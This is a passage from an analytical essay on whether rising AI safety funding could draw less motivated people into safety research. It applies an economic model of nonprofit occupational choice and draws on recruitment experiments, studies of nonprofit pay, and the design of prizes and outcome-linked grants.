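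For example, suppose *α* and *γ* are both 0.5, owners give away 10%, and *A* is 0.9. The test value is 0.9 × √1.1 = 0.944, so motivated people run the nonprofits. They make up 9.6% of the population, and each has a budget of 0.896. The square root of that is 0.946, which is also what a business earns, so motivated people have no reason to move. An unmotivated person would get only 0.896 from a nonprofit, so stays in business. The total output of the nonprofits is 0.096 × 0.946, or about 0.09.

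If *A* rises to 1, businesses earn more and donations grow by 11%, but the test value rises to 1.049. Unmotivated people take over every nonprofit, and output falls to zero. The takeover happens once *A* passes about 0.953, only 6% above its starting value. It would also happen without any economic growth if owners gave away about 24% of their income instead of 10%.

### What outside money does

Aldashev and colleagues then add foreign aid, an amount *Δ* from outside the economy that the nonprofits share equally, as they do local donations. In the example, local donations start at 0.086. Solving the example for different amounts of aid gives the following results.

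| Outside money *Δ* | Who runs the nonprofits | Share of population running them | Budget of each | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Motivated people | 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | Motivated people | 14% | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Just below 0.109 | Motivated people | 19% | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Just above 0.109 | Unmotivated people | 19% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.40 | Unmotivated people | 40% | 1.16 | 0 |
| 0.746 | Unmotivated people | 50% | 1.62 | 0 |
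| 1.00 | Both, 12% of them motivated | 57% | 1.87 | 0.09 |
| 1.32 | Both, 20% of them motivated | 63% | 2.18 | 0.19 |

Outside money works well up to 0.109, where total funding, including local donations, is 2.2 times its original level and output is 2.1 times. But each person who starts a nonprofit leaves business, so the remaining businesses earn more. When 19% of the population runs nonprofits, business income reaches 1. With slightly more outside money, running a nonprofit becomes better than business for unmotivated people and worse for motivated ones, so the two groups swap occupations. The number of nonprofits and their budgets don't change at that point, so a donor who checked only those would not notice the swap.

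Output then stays at zero until outside money reaches about 0.75. By then every unmotivated person runs a nonprofit, and budgets are large enough to bring some motivated people back. With outside money of 1.00, the nonprofits produce about as much as they did with no outside money. Output returns to 0.19 only when donors supply 1.32, about twelve times the amount that first achieved it, and even then four out of five managers keep the money for themselves.

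Output collapses to zero in this example and others like it, but not in every case. If businesses are poor enough that *A* × 2^(1 − *α*) is below 1, all the motivated people move into nonprofits before the unmotivated take over. At the threshold, some motivated managers leave and others stay, so output drops but doesn't reach zero.

Aldashev and colleagues use the result to explain a puzzle in foreign aid research. Many studies of individual projects find that aid helps its intended recipients, but most studies of whole countries find no significant benefit. In the model, a small project succeeds because it leaves the mix of managers unchanged. If donors see this success and expand such projects across the country, the larger sums change who runs them. Similarly, a review of individual AI safety grants, like Sempere's for the Long-Term Future Fund, could find a respectable success rate without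 showing what would happen if the field's budget tripled.

They also conclude that monitoring becomes more valuable as donors become more generous. When budgets are small, the motivated people run the nonprofits anyway, so monitoring changes little. When budgets are large, output may depend on it.

### When two equilibria are possible

In the basic model, an economy in the low-performance equilibrium has no better one available. That changes when Aldashev and colleagues assume that only motivated business owners donate. The same economy can then stay in either a low- or a high-performance equilibrium, because donations depend on where motivated people work. If most of them are in business, they give a lot, and the large budgets attract unmotivated people to the nonprofits. If many of them run nonprofits, fewer donors are left, and the small budgets keep unmotivated people away.

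In a variant of the same example, with *A* at 0.9, motivated owners give away half their income and unmotivated owners give nothing. In the high-performance equilibrium, 17% of the population run nonprofits, and all of them are motivated. Each nonprofit has 0.97 to spend, slightly less than the 0.99 a business earns, and total output is about 0.17. In the low-performance equilibrium, 25% of the population run nonprofits, all of them unmotivated, and each nonprofit has 1.04 to spend. Donations are 59% higher than in the high-performance equilibrium, but output is zero.

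A mixed equilibrium also exists, but it is unstable. If a few motivated managers replaced unmotivated ones, donations would fall, and unmotivated managers would have more reason to leave than motivated ones.

Both stable equilibria exist only when *A* is between 0.866 and 0.913. If motivated owners gave away 20% of their income instead of half, the range would narrow to 0.949 to 0.957. Two stable equilibria are therefore plausible only where motivated people give away a large part of their income.

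The difference matters when someone tries to fix a sector that performs badly. Suppose the economy is in the low-performance equilibrium but the high-performance one also exists. No motivated owner wants to move to a nonprofit alone, since her business pays better. But if a campaign persuaded enough of them to move together, donations would fall and the unmotivated managers would leave, so a temporary campaign may be enough to move the sector to the high-performance equilibrium.

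If *A* were 0.95, the low-performance equilibrium would be the only one. The same campaign might work while it lasted, but afterwards motivated managers would drift back to business and unmotivated people would replace them again. Keeping performance high would require a lasting change, such as tax-financed grants, donors who respond to performance, or nonprofits that monitor one another.

Where both equilibria exist, a few years of generous outside money could also move the economy from the high-performance equilibrium to the low-performance one, and it could stay there after the money was gone. In the basic model, by contrast, removing the outside money would bring the motivated managers back.

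### How well the model fits AI safety

Nobody appears to have published work applying this model to AI safety. In IDEAS, an index of economics papers, the works listed as citing Aldashev and colleagues cover subjects such as corruption, the clustering of aid projects and the transparency of British charities.

In this analogy, heads of safety research groups correspond to nonprofit managers, jobs at AI companies to businesses, and new philanthropic money to foreign aid. The analogy fits some research better than the rest because Aldashev and colleagues assume that nobody can verify what a nonprofit produces. That assumption is nearly true of an argument about future AI systems but false of a tool for finding backdoors.

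In AI safety, however, the word "unmotivated" needs a different meaning. It more plausibly describes someone who does research but chooses projects for reasons that have little to do with safety, since few people enter the field to take a grant as salary and do nothing.

One such reason is prestige. Aldashev and colleagues point out that prestige helps keep motivated people in nonprofits when business pays well, provided they value it more than unmotivated people do. If unmotivated people value it more, it attracts more of them instead. Prestige that grows with the size of a laboratory would work much like pay in the model, because a bigger grant brings more prestige.

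Other researchers may like interesting puzzles. A large grant that nobody monitors lets them work on whatever they enjoy, and limits on salaries would not prevent this. Some of their work would still be useful, since a puzzle someone chose for its beauty sometimes turns out to matter. The loss would therefore be smaller than in the model, but it would be harder to detect, because these people work hard and may sincerely believe their puzzle is important.

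A nonprofit might also choose work that is useful to AI companies because such work leads to jobs there. Higher pay at the companies would then make the nonprofit more attractive as a route to those jobs, even if its own salaries were low. Some of this work would improve safety, although the companies might have paid for it anyway.

None of these people wants to do damage. Auriol and Brilon (2018), in *Nonprofits in the Field*, model a case where some workers care about the mission and others enjoy sabotaging it. In AI safety, harm would more likely come from indifference, for example when a group speeds up the development of dangerous systems and calls the work safety research. The model of Aldashev and colleagues excludes such harm because output in it cannot fall below zero.

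#### Two types of people, all equally skilled

Few people are wholly devoted to a mission or wholly selfish. Aldashev and colleagues show that their main comparison still holds if motivated managers care partly about income. In the example, a manager who gives the mission 80% of the weight in her decisions keeps a third of the budget as pay. She leaves for business only when business income passes about 1.34, whereas a wholly devoted manager leaves when it passes 1. With many degrees of motivation, managers would leave at different points, so output would probably decline gradually instead of collapsing.

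*Altruism and Occupational Choice* (Morduch and Szafarz, 2019) replaces the two types with workers who care to different degrees about what a nonprofit achieves and about the warm glow of helping. Their choices about giving money and time also depend on their means. Morduch and Szafarz find no general rule that people who care only about results do the most for a nonprofit, so a funder who tried to select the purest altruists would not necessarily choose the most useful people.

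The model's assumption that everyone is equally skilled fits AI safety research less well. Research ability varies a great deal, and a brilliant person who mainly likes puzzles might contribute more to safety than a devoted person with little talent. The model also leaves out devoted teams whose theories are wrong, because it assumes that motivated people's results depend only on how much money they spend. The strongest researchers probably have the best offers from AI companies, so rising industry pay could lower the average skill in nonprofits without changing how motivated the staff are. The model doesn't capture this effect, which a funder could easily mistake for a loss of motivation.

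#### Equal shares of the money

AI safety funders choose among applicants rather than dividing their money equally. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, by a participant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, describes comparing applicants in 2024 and 2025 and finding more good ones than the fund could support. A few large funders also supply most of the field's money. Aldashev and colleagues accept that the low-performance equilibrium would be less likely with large donors who can learn something about managers at a reasonable cost.

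Even modest skill at choosing applicants can help prevent unmotivated people from taking over. If funders in the example give motivated applicants 20% more than unmotivated ones on average, unmotivated people take over only when business income passes 1.2, rather than 1. This assumes that funders' judgements favour motivated people. If the judgements are no better than chance, the expected grant is the same for everyone, as in the model. If funders mainly reward confident proposals, unmotivated people who are good at writing them could receive more than their share.

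Aldashev and colleagues examine a similar case, in which nonprofits compete for donations by spending time on fundraising. Motivated managers spend half their time on it and the rest on the mission, while unmotivated managers who compete spend all their time on it. Fundraising is tiring, and unmotivated people get only money from the job, so the effort deters some of them. With owners giving away 10%, *α* at 0.5 and *A* at 0.96, unmotivated people run every nonprofit in the basic model, but about 82% of managers are motivated when nonprofits compete for funds. The result would be less reassuring for AI safety if people who like prestige also enjoy fundraising.

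#### Freedom to set one's own pay

The assumption that managers can pay themselves whatever they like exaggerates even for charities, but it has some basis. Aldashev and colleagues cite Fisman and Hubbard's finding that managers' pay at American nonprofits follows donations more closely in states with weaker oversight. AI safety funders normally see a budget before they make a grant, and they would turn down a researcher who asked for the whole sum as salary.

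A limit on pay would change the result. Suppose funders in the example let managers pay themselves at most 0.9. Every business earns more than that once any nonprofits exist, so no unmotivated person would want to run a nonprofit. With outside money of 0.40, motivated people would run all the nonprofits and produce about 0.42, instead of nothing.

This supports a common-sense reply to the whole argument, that anyone who wants to get rich will join an AI company instead. But unmotivated people also want things that a pay limit doesn't remove, such as prestige, pleasant puzzles or a stepping stone to another job, and Aldashev and colleagues note that aid organisations have hidden private benefits in their overheads. A strict limit would also do more harm in AI safety than in the model, where motivated managers work for nothing. Coefficient Giving's support for higher salaries may be the right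 policy, but it makes it harder for researchers to show motivation by accepting much less than a company would pay.

#### When the donors and the rival employers are the same industry

AI safety is also much smaller, relative to the industry around it, than the nonprofit sector in the model. In the example, outside money causes the collapse only because new nonprofits draw so many people away from business that business incomes rise to 1. Safety groups employ far too few people to raise pay at AI companies.

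Suppose instead that business income stays fixed at 0.95. While there are still motivated people in business, extra money creates more nonprofits with motivated managers, each with a budget of about 0.90, and unmotivated people have no reason to join them. Once every motivated person runs a nonprofit, further money raises the budgets of existing nonprofits until they reach 0.95, when unmotivated people begin to enter. They waste what they receive, but the motivated managers stay, so output stops growing rather than falling. If PierreChuzeville is right that AI safety may be heading for a "funding shock", this version of the model suggests that much of the new money could be wasted, but not that it would drive good researchers away.

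The outlook is worse if business income is fixed at 1.1. An unmotivated person will run a nonprofit for a budget of 1.1, but a motivated person will give up her business only for at least 1.21, the square of 1.1. Unmotivated people therefore enter first, and their entry keeps each nonprofit's budget at 1.1. More donations only create more nonprofits like theirs, unless the supply of unmotivated people runs out. In a small field, then, who runs the nonprofits depends largely on what people could earn elsewhere, not on how much is donated.

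An AI boom raises pay at AI companies, which tempts motivated researchers away, and makes donors richer, which funds others to replace them. In the model, a rise in *A* has the same two effects. A crash would reverse them. If *A* fell from 1 to 0.9 in the example, donations would drop by about 10%, but output would rise from zero to 0.09 because motivated people would return. Aldashev and colleagues hypothesize that recessions may improve the mix of people in nonprofits, and they leave this for others to test.

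No one can say which side of the line AI safety is on, because the number 1 comes from how the model compares money with results and has no equivalent in dollars. If motivated people in the example cared 1.5 times as much about the same results, they would leave only when business income passed 2.25. People who think their research might prevent a catastrophe probably care a great deal about its results, and perhaps more as AI systems become more capable. Technical progress could therefore strengthen their reasons to stay while it raises the pay they could get by leaving.

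The model also leaves out savings. An early employee who got rich from an AI company's shares gives up little that she needs by leaving to run a nonprofit. A boom could therefore draw motivated people into safety research as well as out of it, especially once AI companies go public and employees can sell their shares. Some of those employees might instead want the status of running a laboratory, and a funder would find it hard to tell them from the motivated ones.

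How long any damage would last depends on which version of the model AI safety resembles. The Next Web reports that Coefficient Giving described its recent increase in funding as a one-off surge, not a new normal level. In the basic model, the harm from a surge should end when the surge does. It could last longer in the version with two equilibria, in which motivated people in business supply the donations. Some people who worry about AI work at AI companies and donate part of what they earn. If many more chose to do that instead of research, their gifts could attract less motivated people to the research jobs they passed up. This feedback is probably weak at present, because most of the field's money comes from a few donors whose giving does not depend on where safety-minded researchers work. It would become stronger if employees of AI companies supplied most of the money.

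## Does more money attract less motivated people?

In Aldashev and colleagues' model, unmotivated people enter the nonprofit sector when the money there is worth more to them than what they could earn in business. Economists have tested part of this idea by advertising the same socially useful job with different rewards and comparing the applicants. Experiments in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia had different results.

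### Three recruitment experiments

In 2011 the Mexican government wanted to hire 350 agents to improve public services in poor and often violent areas. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the recruitment drive as an experiment. They randomly chose 65 of 106 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos, then about $500, while the other 41 advertised 3,750 pesos. Applicants took a three-hour exam that covered intelligence, personality and interest in public service.

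Among the 2,254 applicants, those at the higher-wage sites had earned 22% more in their previous jobs, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. They also scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test and 0.09 higher on an index of motivation for public service, which included compassion and belief in social justice. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread around the average.)

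The difference in motivation is small. With this many applicants, chance would typically produce a gap of at least 0.04 between two groups. People competing for a job also have a reason to exaggerate their compassion. It is safer to conclude, as Dal Bó and colleagues do, that there was no evidence that higher pay attracted less motivated people. They did not measure how well the recruits later did the job.

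Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, reached a less comfortable conclusion in Uganda. BRAC, a large development organisation, recruits women from its microfinance groups as part-time health promoters. They visit households, give health advice, check on pregnant women and new mothers, and earn money by selling medicines and household goods. Their earnings vary widely, so Deserranno could describe the same job with different figures. Some women read that they would earn at least 7,000 shillings a month (about $2), others that they could earn up to 30,000 (about $9) or up to 200,000 (about $59).

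In the recruitment part of *Financial Incentives as Signals*, which covered 4,863 women in 315 groups, advertising higher earnings attracted 36% more applicants. But women who had already volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when the advertised figure was high, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*. After two years, recruits who had seen the highest figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit than those who had seen the lowest. J-PAL describes this as a 72% higher dropout rate, which implies that roughly 33% of the first group and 19% of the second quit. Recruits who had seen the lowest figure also carried out more checks on mothers and received better performance scores.

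Deserranno had other women read the leaflets and asked what they thought of the job. In the comparison group, 40.3% thought that private goals such as earning money came before social goals such as improving the community's health. Showing the highest pay figure raised this share by 6.9 percentage points. Some motivated women therefore seem not to have applied because high pay made the job look less useful to others. In the model of Aldashev and colleagues, by contrast, a larger budget never puts off a motivated manager.

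Some of the women recruited may have cared about health but quit out of disappointment, because they expected $59 a month and earned much less. But disappointment cannot explain why experienced volunteers were less likely to apply.

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues tested job posters in Zambia that advertised a career instead of a wage. The government was creating a civil service job, community health assistant, to replace informal workers, often volunteers, who worked for charities. It planned to place two assistants in each of 167 communities. Posters in some districts invited people to serve their community, while posters in others invited them to "boost your career" and listed better-paid positions that an assistant might eventually reach, such as nurse or doctor. Neither poster mentioned the job's pay, which the government had not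 yet decided.

After hiring the assistants, the government gave them all the same information about careers and trained them together for a year. Surveys before and after the training showed that their beliefs about career benefits converged. Any later differences in their work would therefore come mainly from the kind of people each poster had attracted, rather than from differences in what they hoped to gain.

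As critics of career incentives would expect, the career posters attracted applicants who were more talented on average but less prosocial, meaning less concerned with the welfare of others. But the people hired were more talented than those hired in the other districts and just as prosocial. They made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at the health centre, and the share of children under five who were underweight fell by 25%.

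### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Larger reward | Motivation of applicants | Work of the people hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | A wage one-third higher | About the same, or slightly higher | Not measured |
| Uganda | Much higher advertised earnings | Lower | Worse, and more of them quit |
| Zambia | A civil service career | Lower on average | Better |

How employers chose among applicants explains part of the difference. Ashraf and colleagues reason that talented people have better offers elsewhere, so a talented person who applies for a modest job must care a lot about the work.

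Suppose each person has a talent score, equal to the value of her best offer elsewhere, and a concern score between 0 and 4, equal to the value she puts on helping people. She applies if her concern plus the job's career benefits is at least as large as her talent. When the benefits are worth 1, the most talented applicant has a talent of 5 and a concern of 4. When the benefits rise to 2, people with a talent of 5 need a concern of only 3 to apply, but the most talented applicant now has a talent of 6 and still needs a concern of 4. An employer who hires at random therefore gets people who care less on average, while one who hires the most talented applicants gets more talent and the same concern.

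The selection panels in Zambia put a high weight on talent, so they hired from the top of the applicant pool. BRAC had less choice because, on average, two women applied for each vacancy in the low-pay group and three in the high-pay group, compared with about six applicants per job in Mexico.

A funder that can recognise skill may therefore get motivated researchers without measuring their motivation. This would work best for research such as the backdoor tool and poorly for arguments about future systems, because a funder who cannot tell a skilled theorist from a confident one is hiring almost at random.

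It also depends on talented people giving something up. If the benefits in the example rose to 6, a person with a talent of 6 would apply even if her concern were 0. This is a reason for nonprofits to pay somewhat less than AI companies, though the example cannot show how much less.

The effect of high pay also depends on what people infer from it. The Ugandan job mixed health visits with selling goods, and applicants knew little about it, so high pay could easily make it look like sales work. The public purpose of the Mexican and Zambian jobs was probably clearer. A researcher who has followed AI safety for years will not learn much about its purpose from a salary, but a student who first hears of the field through an advertisement might. Pay could therefore have a stronger effect on motivation as the field recruits further from its original community.

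The size of the reward may matter too. In an online experiment by Vladasel, Parker and colleagues (2022), *Revenue Drift, Incentives, and Effort Allocation in Social Enterprises*, participants chose between imaginary businesses, nonprofits and social enterprises, which pursue both profit and a social mission. They then divided their effort between earning money for themselves and earning it for a good cause. Large bonuses for commercial work attracted slightly less compassionate people to the social enterprises, while small bonuses made no difference to who joined. But size alone cannot explain the Ugandan results, because the women who had read about earnings of up to $9 also performed worse than the low-pay group.

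Skill and motivation may also go together more in some places than in others. J-PAL suggests that the traits behind public service motivation may resemble those that other employers value, in which case better pay would attract people who are both skilled and motivated. The Zambian results suggest the opposite for the average applicant. Nobody knows which pattern AI safety follows more closely, since some of its most capable researchers worry deeply about the technology and others mainly enjoy building it.

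Even where recruitment changes who applies, other policies may matter more. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a presentation about improving public health services, reports that community monitoring and financial incentives made a difference, while recruitment did little.

### What happens in existing nonprofits

The experiments varied the rewards for jobs with a clear employer and some supervision. Aldashev and colleagues write about managers who control an organisation's money. The evidence on these managers is weaker because nobody assigned donations or oversight at random.

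Aldashev and colleagues note that Fisman and Hubbard (2005) found two differences in American states with weak oversight: pay was more closely linked to donations, and nonprofits put a smaller share of donations into their endowments. Managers of larger organisations might deserve higher pay in any state, so the difference between states is more informative than the link between donations and pay alone. But states with strict oversight may differ in other ways, such as having older or richer charities.

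The comparison also cannot show whether weak oversight attracts people who want money, as in the model, or leads the same people to pay themselves more. A funder would need to respond differently to each, because better accounting might be enough to restrain an existing manager but would not make her care about the mission.

Malani and Choi (2005) used pay data from 2,700 American nursing homes and found that nonprofit managers behaved as if they cared about profits as much as managers of for-profit homes did. This weakens the assumption that a nonprofit's legal form attracts devoted people. But a board might reward a manager for producing a surplus that it intends to spend on better care. The finding also may not apply to research nonprofits that live on grants, because nursing homes sell a service and compete with businesses.

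Aldashev and colleagues also cite Frumkin and Keating (2001), who found that chief executives earned significantly more at nonprofits with free cash flow (money left over after necessary spending). These executives may have taken advantage of the spare money to get higher pay, but it may also be that good executives produced the spare money.

Foreign aid provides examples closer to the model. *Dangerous Correlations* (Bano 2008) surveyed 40 civil society organisations in Pakistan and found a strong correlation between receiving international aid and having no members. Organisations that relied on development aid had none. Members who had given their time freely may have left when aid arrived, or aid may have attracted founders who never wanted members. Donors may also have preferred professional organisations, which can write reports and keep accounts but tend to have few members. The correlation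 alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A lack of members would mean less in AI safety because a laboratory may need a dozen specialists and no mass membership. A closer parallel would be a research group whose unpaid collaborators stopped contributing after its leaders received a large grant.

The 2014 paper also mentions accounts from Chad and other developing countries, in which generous aid led to opportunism and let local elites take over projects. In 2018, Aldashev and colleagues also cited case studies of aid organisations in developing countries and of humanitarian emergencies, including studies of Ugandan organisations and a book on the Asian tsunami.

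Emergencies are useful to study because donations can jump within days for reasons unrelated to the quality of the charities. But a disaster also destroys roads, creates urgent needs and forces organisations to hire quickly. If relief work goes badly, the cause may be haste rather than the motives of new managers. Case studies chosen to support a theory can show that its mechanism is plausible, but they give little idea of how often it operates.

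### Evidence from AI safety

Nobody appears to have run a comparable recruitment experiment in AI safety, so funders have to rely on indirect signs, most of which have more than one explanation.

Someone who leaves an AI company for a nonprofit at half the salary gives strong evidence that she values the work, or at least something other than money. A colleague who joined the nonprofit after failing to get a job at a company gave up much less. Comparing average salaries would treat the two alike, so a useful study would have to record the job offers people turned down.

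Moves between nonprofits and companies are also ambiguous evidence of motivation. A researcher may leave a nonprofit because a company pays more, or because she thinks she can make dangerous systems safer from inside. She might have both reasons and be unsure which matters more. Surveys of motives can also mislead, since applicants know that funders want to hear about safety. A better test would be to ask researchers to choose between realistic jobs that differ in pay, prestige and usefulness, and then check which jobs they later take.

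Even acceptance rates can mislead, because a programme can look more selective while accepting more weak applicants. Suppose a training programme accepts 50 of 500 applicants, and after its budget grows it accepts 100 of 2,000. Its acceptance rate has fallen from 10% to 5%. But if the number of strong applicants has risen only from 50 to 80, the programme could have filled every place with a strong applicant before, and now it accepts at least 20 weaker ones.

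The Survival and Flourishing Fund had more good applicants than it could fund, which suggests that extra money had not used up the supply of good projects by 2025. But only one participant reported this, and much of the field's growth came later. Comparing the people who entered before and after that growth would be useful, but AI companies, public concern and the technology also changed over those years, so any difference might not be due to money.

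Researchers could also repeat Fisman and Hubbard's test with AI safety groups. American nonprofits report their leaders' pay in public tax filings, so researchers could check whether pay rises with donations and whether the link is weaker at groups with independent boards. Such a study would miss other rewards, such as prestige.

### Whether the field needs more founders

Supporters of higher pay think AI safety has too few skilled staff and too few people who can start and run organisations, and that low salaries make both shortages worse. If they are right, a funder who keeps pay low to test people's devotion may exclude parents, people with debts and excellent managers who could earn more elsewhere.

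In the second stage of the Mexican experiment, the researchers randomly chose which eligible applicants would receive job offers. The higher wage raised the acceptance rate from 42.9% to 58%. It also made unattractive jobs easier to fill. At the lower wage, each extra ten kilometres from home reduced acceptance by 2.7 percentage points, while at the higher wage distance had almost no effect. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate a labour supply elasticity of around 2, meaning a 10% raise would increase the number of willing workers by about 20%. The figure may be very different for AI researchers, but higher pay could similarly offset drawbacks such as short contracts and uncertain grants.

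Founders are harder to judge than ordinary staff. Some researchers start an organisation reluctantly, because they have found work they can't do alone. Others decide to build an organisation first and then look for a research programme. The second group may be better at hiring and management, which the field needs. But customers eventually leave a business whose founder chooses a bad product, while the founder of a safety nonprofit gets most of her feedback from funders, AI companies and colleagues whose respect she wants. Someone who hopes to lead a hundred people has strong reasons to choose research that pleases the largest funder or the companies, even if she cares about safety.

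Higher pay could make this problem worse if it mainly attracts people who want to lead large groups. It could also help by letting a reluctant researcher afford to leave a secure job. Paying a strong manager to work alongside that researcher might do more good than waiting for one person with both sets of skills. Training programmes can choose mentors who disagree about which research matters, so that new founders hear more than one view, and require those mentors to declare conflicts of interest.

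### How the model's predictions fare

The Ugandan and Zambian experiments support the prediction that larger rewards attract less motivated applicants, but the Mexican one does not. There is less support for the further prediction that results will suffer, because in Zambia the recruits attracted by careers did better work. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that applicants are equally skilled.

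Fisman and Hubbard's findings fit the claim that weak oversight lets managers benefit from donations, but they may not support the claim that weak oversight changes who becomes a manager. None of these studies tested the model's most alarming predictions, that a sector's output can fall as its funding rises and that the damage can last after the money is gone. Testing those predictions would require comparing whole sectors with different amounts of funding, and a recruitment experiment varies only the rewards for particular jobs.

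In research organisations, even the first prediction remains untested. An AI safety funder could test it by randomly varying whether advertisements stress salary or the purpose of the work, then giving everyone the same full information before they accept. The experiment would need many applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% level of significance, each of two groups needs about

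*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

people. A difference of 0.09, as in Mexico, would require about 1,900 applicants in each group. A difference of 0.3 would require only about 175, so a single large programme might detect a serious decline in motivation but would easily miss a mild one. Measuring the effect on research would be harder still. Ashraf and colleagues could count household visits and weigh children, while the safety funder would first have to find a measure of good research that it trusted.

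## Outcome-linked grants and prizes

In Aldashev and colleagues' model, unmotivated managers do so much damage because they receive the same money whether or not they produce anything. A funder could instead pay only for results. Someone who cares only about income would then have a reason to do useful research, provided the results the funder pays for are the ones it wants. That condition is fairly easy to meet for a backdoor detector but very hard for a theory about future AI systems.

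### From a stated result to a payment

A funder that wants a better backdoor detector can describe the result, set a price, write a test, name a judge and pay whoever passes. The test has to count false alarms as well as backdoors found, and the judge has to keep the test models secret, or entrants will tune their detectors to those models.

The ARC Prize is a contest for programs that solve visual puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers report leading scores only on unpublished puzzles. The contest measures capability rather than safety, and its scoring is exact. Even so, in 2024 it paid $25,000 for the highest score and $50,000 for the best paper, which a score alone could not identify. Nobody won the grand prize that year.

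Entrants also have to trust the judge. XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large technology contests, once added rules partway through a contest, and many teams dropped out. It then awarded no grand prize, although several teams had met the numerical criteria. After a dispute like that, a careful team will want a larger prize before entering another contest.

The right size for a prize depends on how many teams compete. Suppose a backdoor project costs $200,000, each team has a 30% chance of success, and five teams enter. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If successful teams are equally likely to win, each team has a 16.6% chance of the prize, so the prize must be about $1.2 million for a team to cover its costs on average. The funder pays out 83% of the time, so it spends $1 million on average, the same as giving each of the five teams a $200,000 grant.

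So a prize does not automatically save money. It can if weak teams know they are weak and stay away, since a grantmaker would struggle to identify them. It can also save money if entrants want something besides the prize. The 26 teams that competed for the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE for private spaceflight together spent more than $100 million. The teams and their backers paid for this, partly in the hope of fame and a future business, though supporters of prizes often describe it as a tenfold return on the donor's money. A team working on a safety problem with no customers has less to gain beyond the prize itself.

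#### Who carries the risk

An outcome-linked grant can pay the researcher at each milestone. An advance commitment is a promise to buy a product, or to top up its price, once it meets a stated standard. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries.

| Arrangement | When the money arrives | Who loses if the research fails | Who can afford to take part |
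|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone grant | In stages | The funder loses the payments already made, and the researcher loses the rest | Small groups, if the first payment covers their early costs |
| Prize | After the result, often to one winner | Every team that does not win | Teams with savings, salaries or investors |
| Advance commitment | As buyers receive a product that meets the standard | The supplier | Companies that can finance both development and production |

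A doctoral student with an idea about deception in AI systems lacks the laboratories, factories and access to credit that vaccine makers already had. As far as one observer could tell, every winner of the AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, either worked on the subject full time or had financial support. One winner replied that they had done the research in their spare time alongside coursework.

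In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney suggests combining a prize with some upfront funding, and paying for partial results so that teams share what they find. Without such payments, competing teams have a reason to keep their tools and failed experiments secret, and may repeat each other's mistakes.

Delayed prizes also have to be larger. If the team in the example borrows at 15% a year and the funder pays three years later, the $1.2 million prize has to rise to about $1.8 million. Delaney points out that a donor with fast-growing investments can keep the money invested in the meantime, which might more than double the amount available. A reader of Delaney's essay objected that this helps only if the donor expects higher returns than the researchers do. A researcher who could double her money in a year would value £2 million next year no more than £1 million today.

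### What a bonus does to the rest of the work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. When one task is rewarded, the worker gives up more by spending time on any other. If the tasks compete for the same effort and the unmeasured ones matter enough, it can be best to pay no bonus for the measured task, even when the employer measures it perfectly.

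Suppose a researcher has 10 units of effort. She spends *m* on measured work, such as raising a benchmark score, and *u* on unmeasured work, such as checking whether the benchmark means anything. She chooses the split that maximises

4√*m* + 4√*u* + *b* · *m*,

where the first two terms are her own satisfaction from each kind of work and *b* is the bonus for each unit of measured work. At the best split, one more unit of effort is worth the same to her in either place, so

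2 ÷ √*m* + *b* = 2 ÷ √*u*.

Without a bonus, she divides her effort equally, 5 and 5. With *b* = 1, she spends about 8.6 units on measured work and 1.4 on the rest. If the value of her research to the funder is √(*m* · *u*), each kind of work is useless without the other, and the bonus lowers that value from 5 to about 3.5. The funder pays a bonus of about 8.6 for this less valuable research, although the measured results look much better.

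A smaller bonus does less harm. With *b* = 0.25, she chooses about 6.3 and 3.7, and the value falls only to 4.8. If the funder cares only about measured work, a bonus of 1 raises the value from 5 to 8.6. Paying for a backdoor detector is close to that case if the detector has to pass a varied and secret test. The bonus is dangerous when the test covers half of what the funder needs and only the researcher can supply the other half.

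#### Universities and clinics

Australia began to distribute some university funding by publication count in the early 1990s. In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Linda Butler found that the country's share of publications in a leading index had risen by 25% in a decade, while the citation impact of its research had fallen relative to that of other countries. She blamed formulas that rewarded the number of papers and gave little weight to quality. The multitask model predicts this result, but *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström, 2017) repeated the analysis with a longer series of data and concluded that both the quantity and the quality of Australian research had improved. Neither study could observe how Australian research would have changed without the formulas, so the policy's effect remains uncertain.

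Evidence from health care is stronger because researchers could compare similar clinics over the same period. Basinga and colleagues (2011) studied 166 clinics in Rwanda, some of which earned extra money for particular services while the others got the same extra money unconditionally. Payment for results raised the number of births in clinics by 23%. Preventive visits rose by 56% for children under two and by 132% for children aged two to four. But the share of women who completed four prenatal visits did not improve, nor did the share of children with all their vaccinations.

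The effects were largest for services that paid well and took little effort from the staff. A clinic can deliver a baby for any woman who arrives, but it has to persuade her to come back for four prenatal visits. The study supports paying for results, because the clinics did more with the same money, and it also shows that people respond strongly to how much each service pays.

In Holmström and Milgrom's theory, a funder can also avoid the problem by giving the two kinds of work to different people. If one researcher does only measured work for a bonus, and another does only unmeasured work on a salary, the bonus cannot draw the second researcher away from her task. But the funder then has to choose the salaried researcher with few results to judge by. The split may also harm research in which one person needs to do both, as when the person who builds a benchmark is the most likely to notice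 its faults.

### Paying people to explore

The multitask model treats effort as the scarce resource, but a funder may care more about whether researchers try anything new. The economist Gustavo Manso modelled this as a choice between a familiar method and an untested one. He found that the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward later success.

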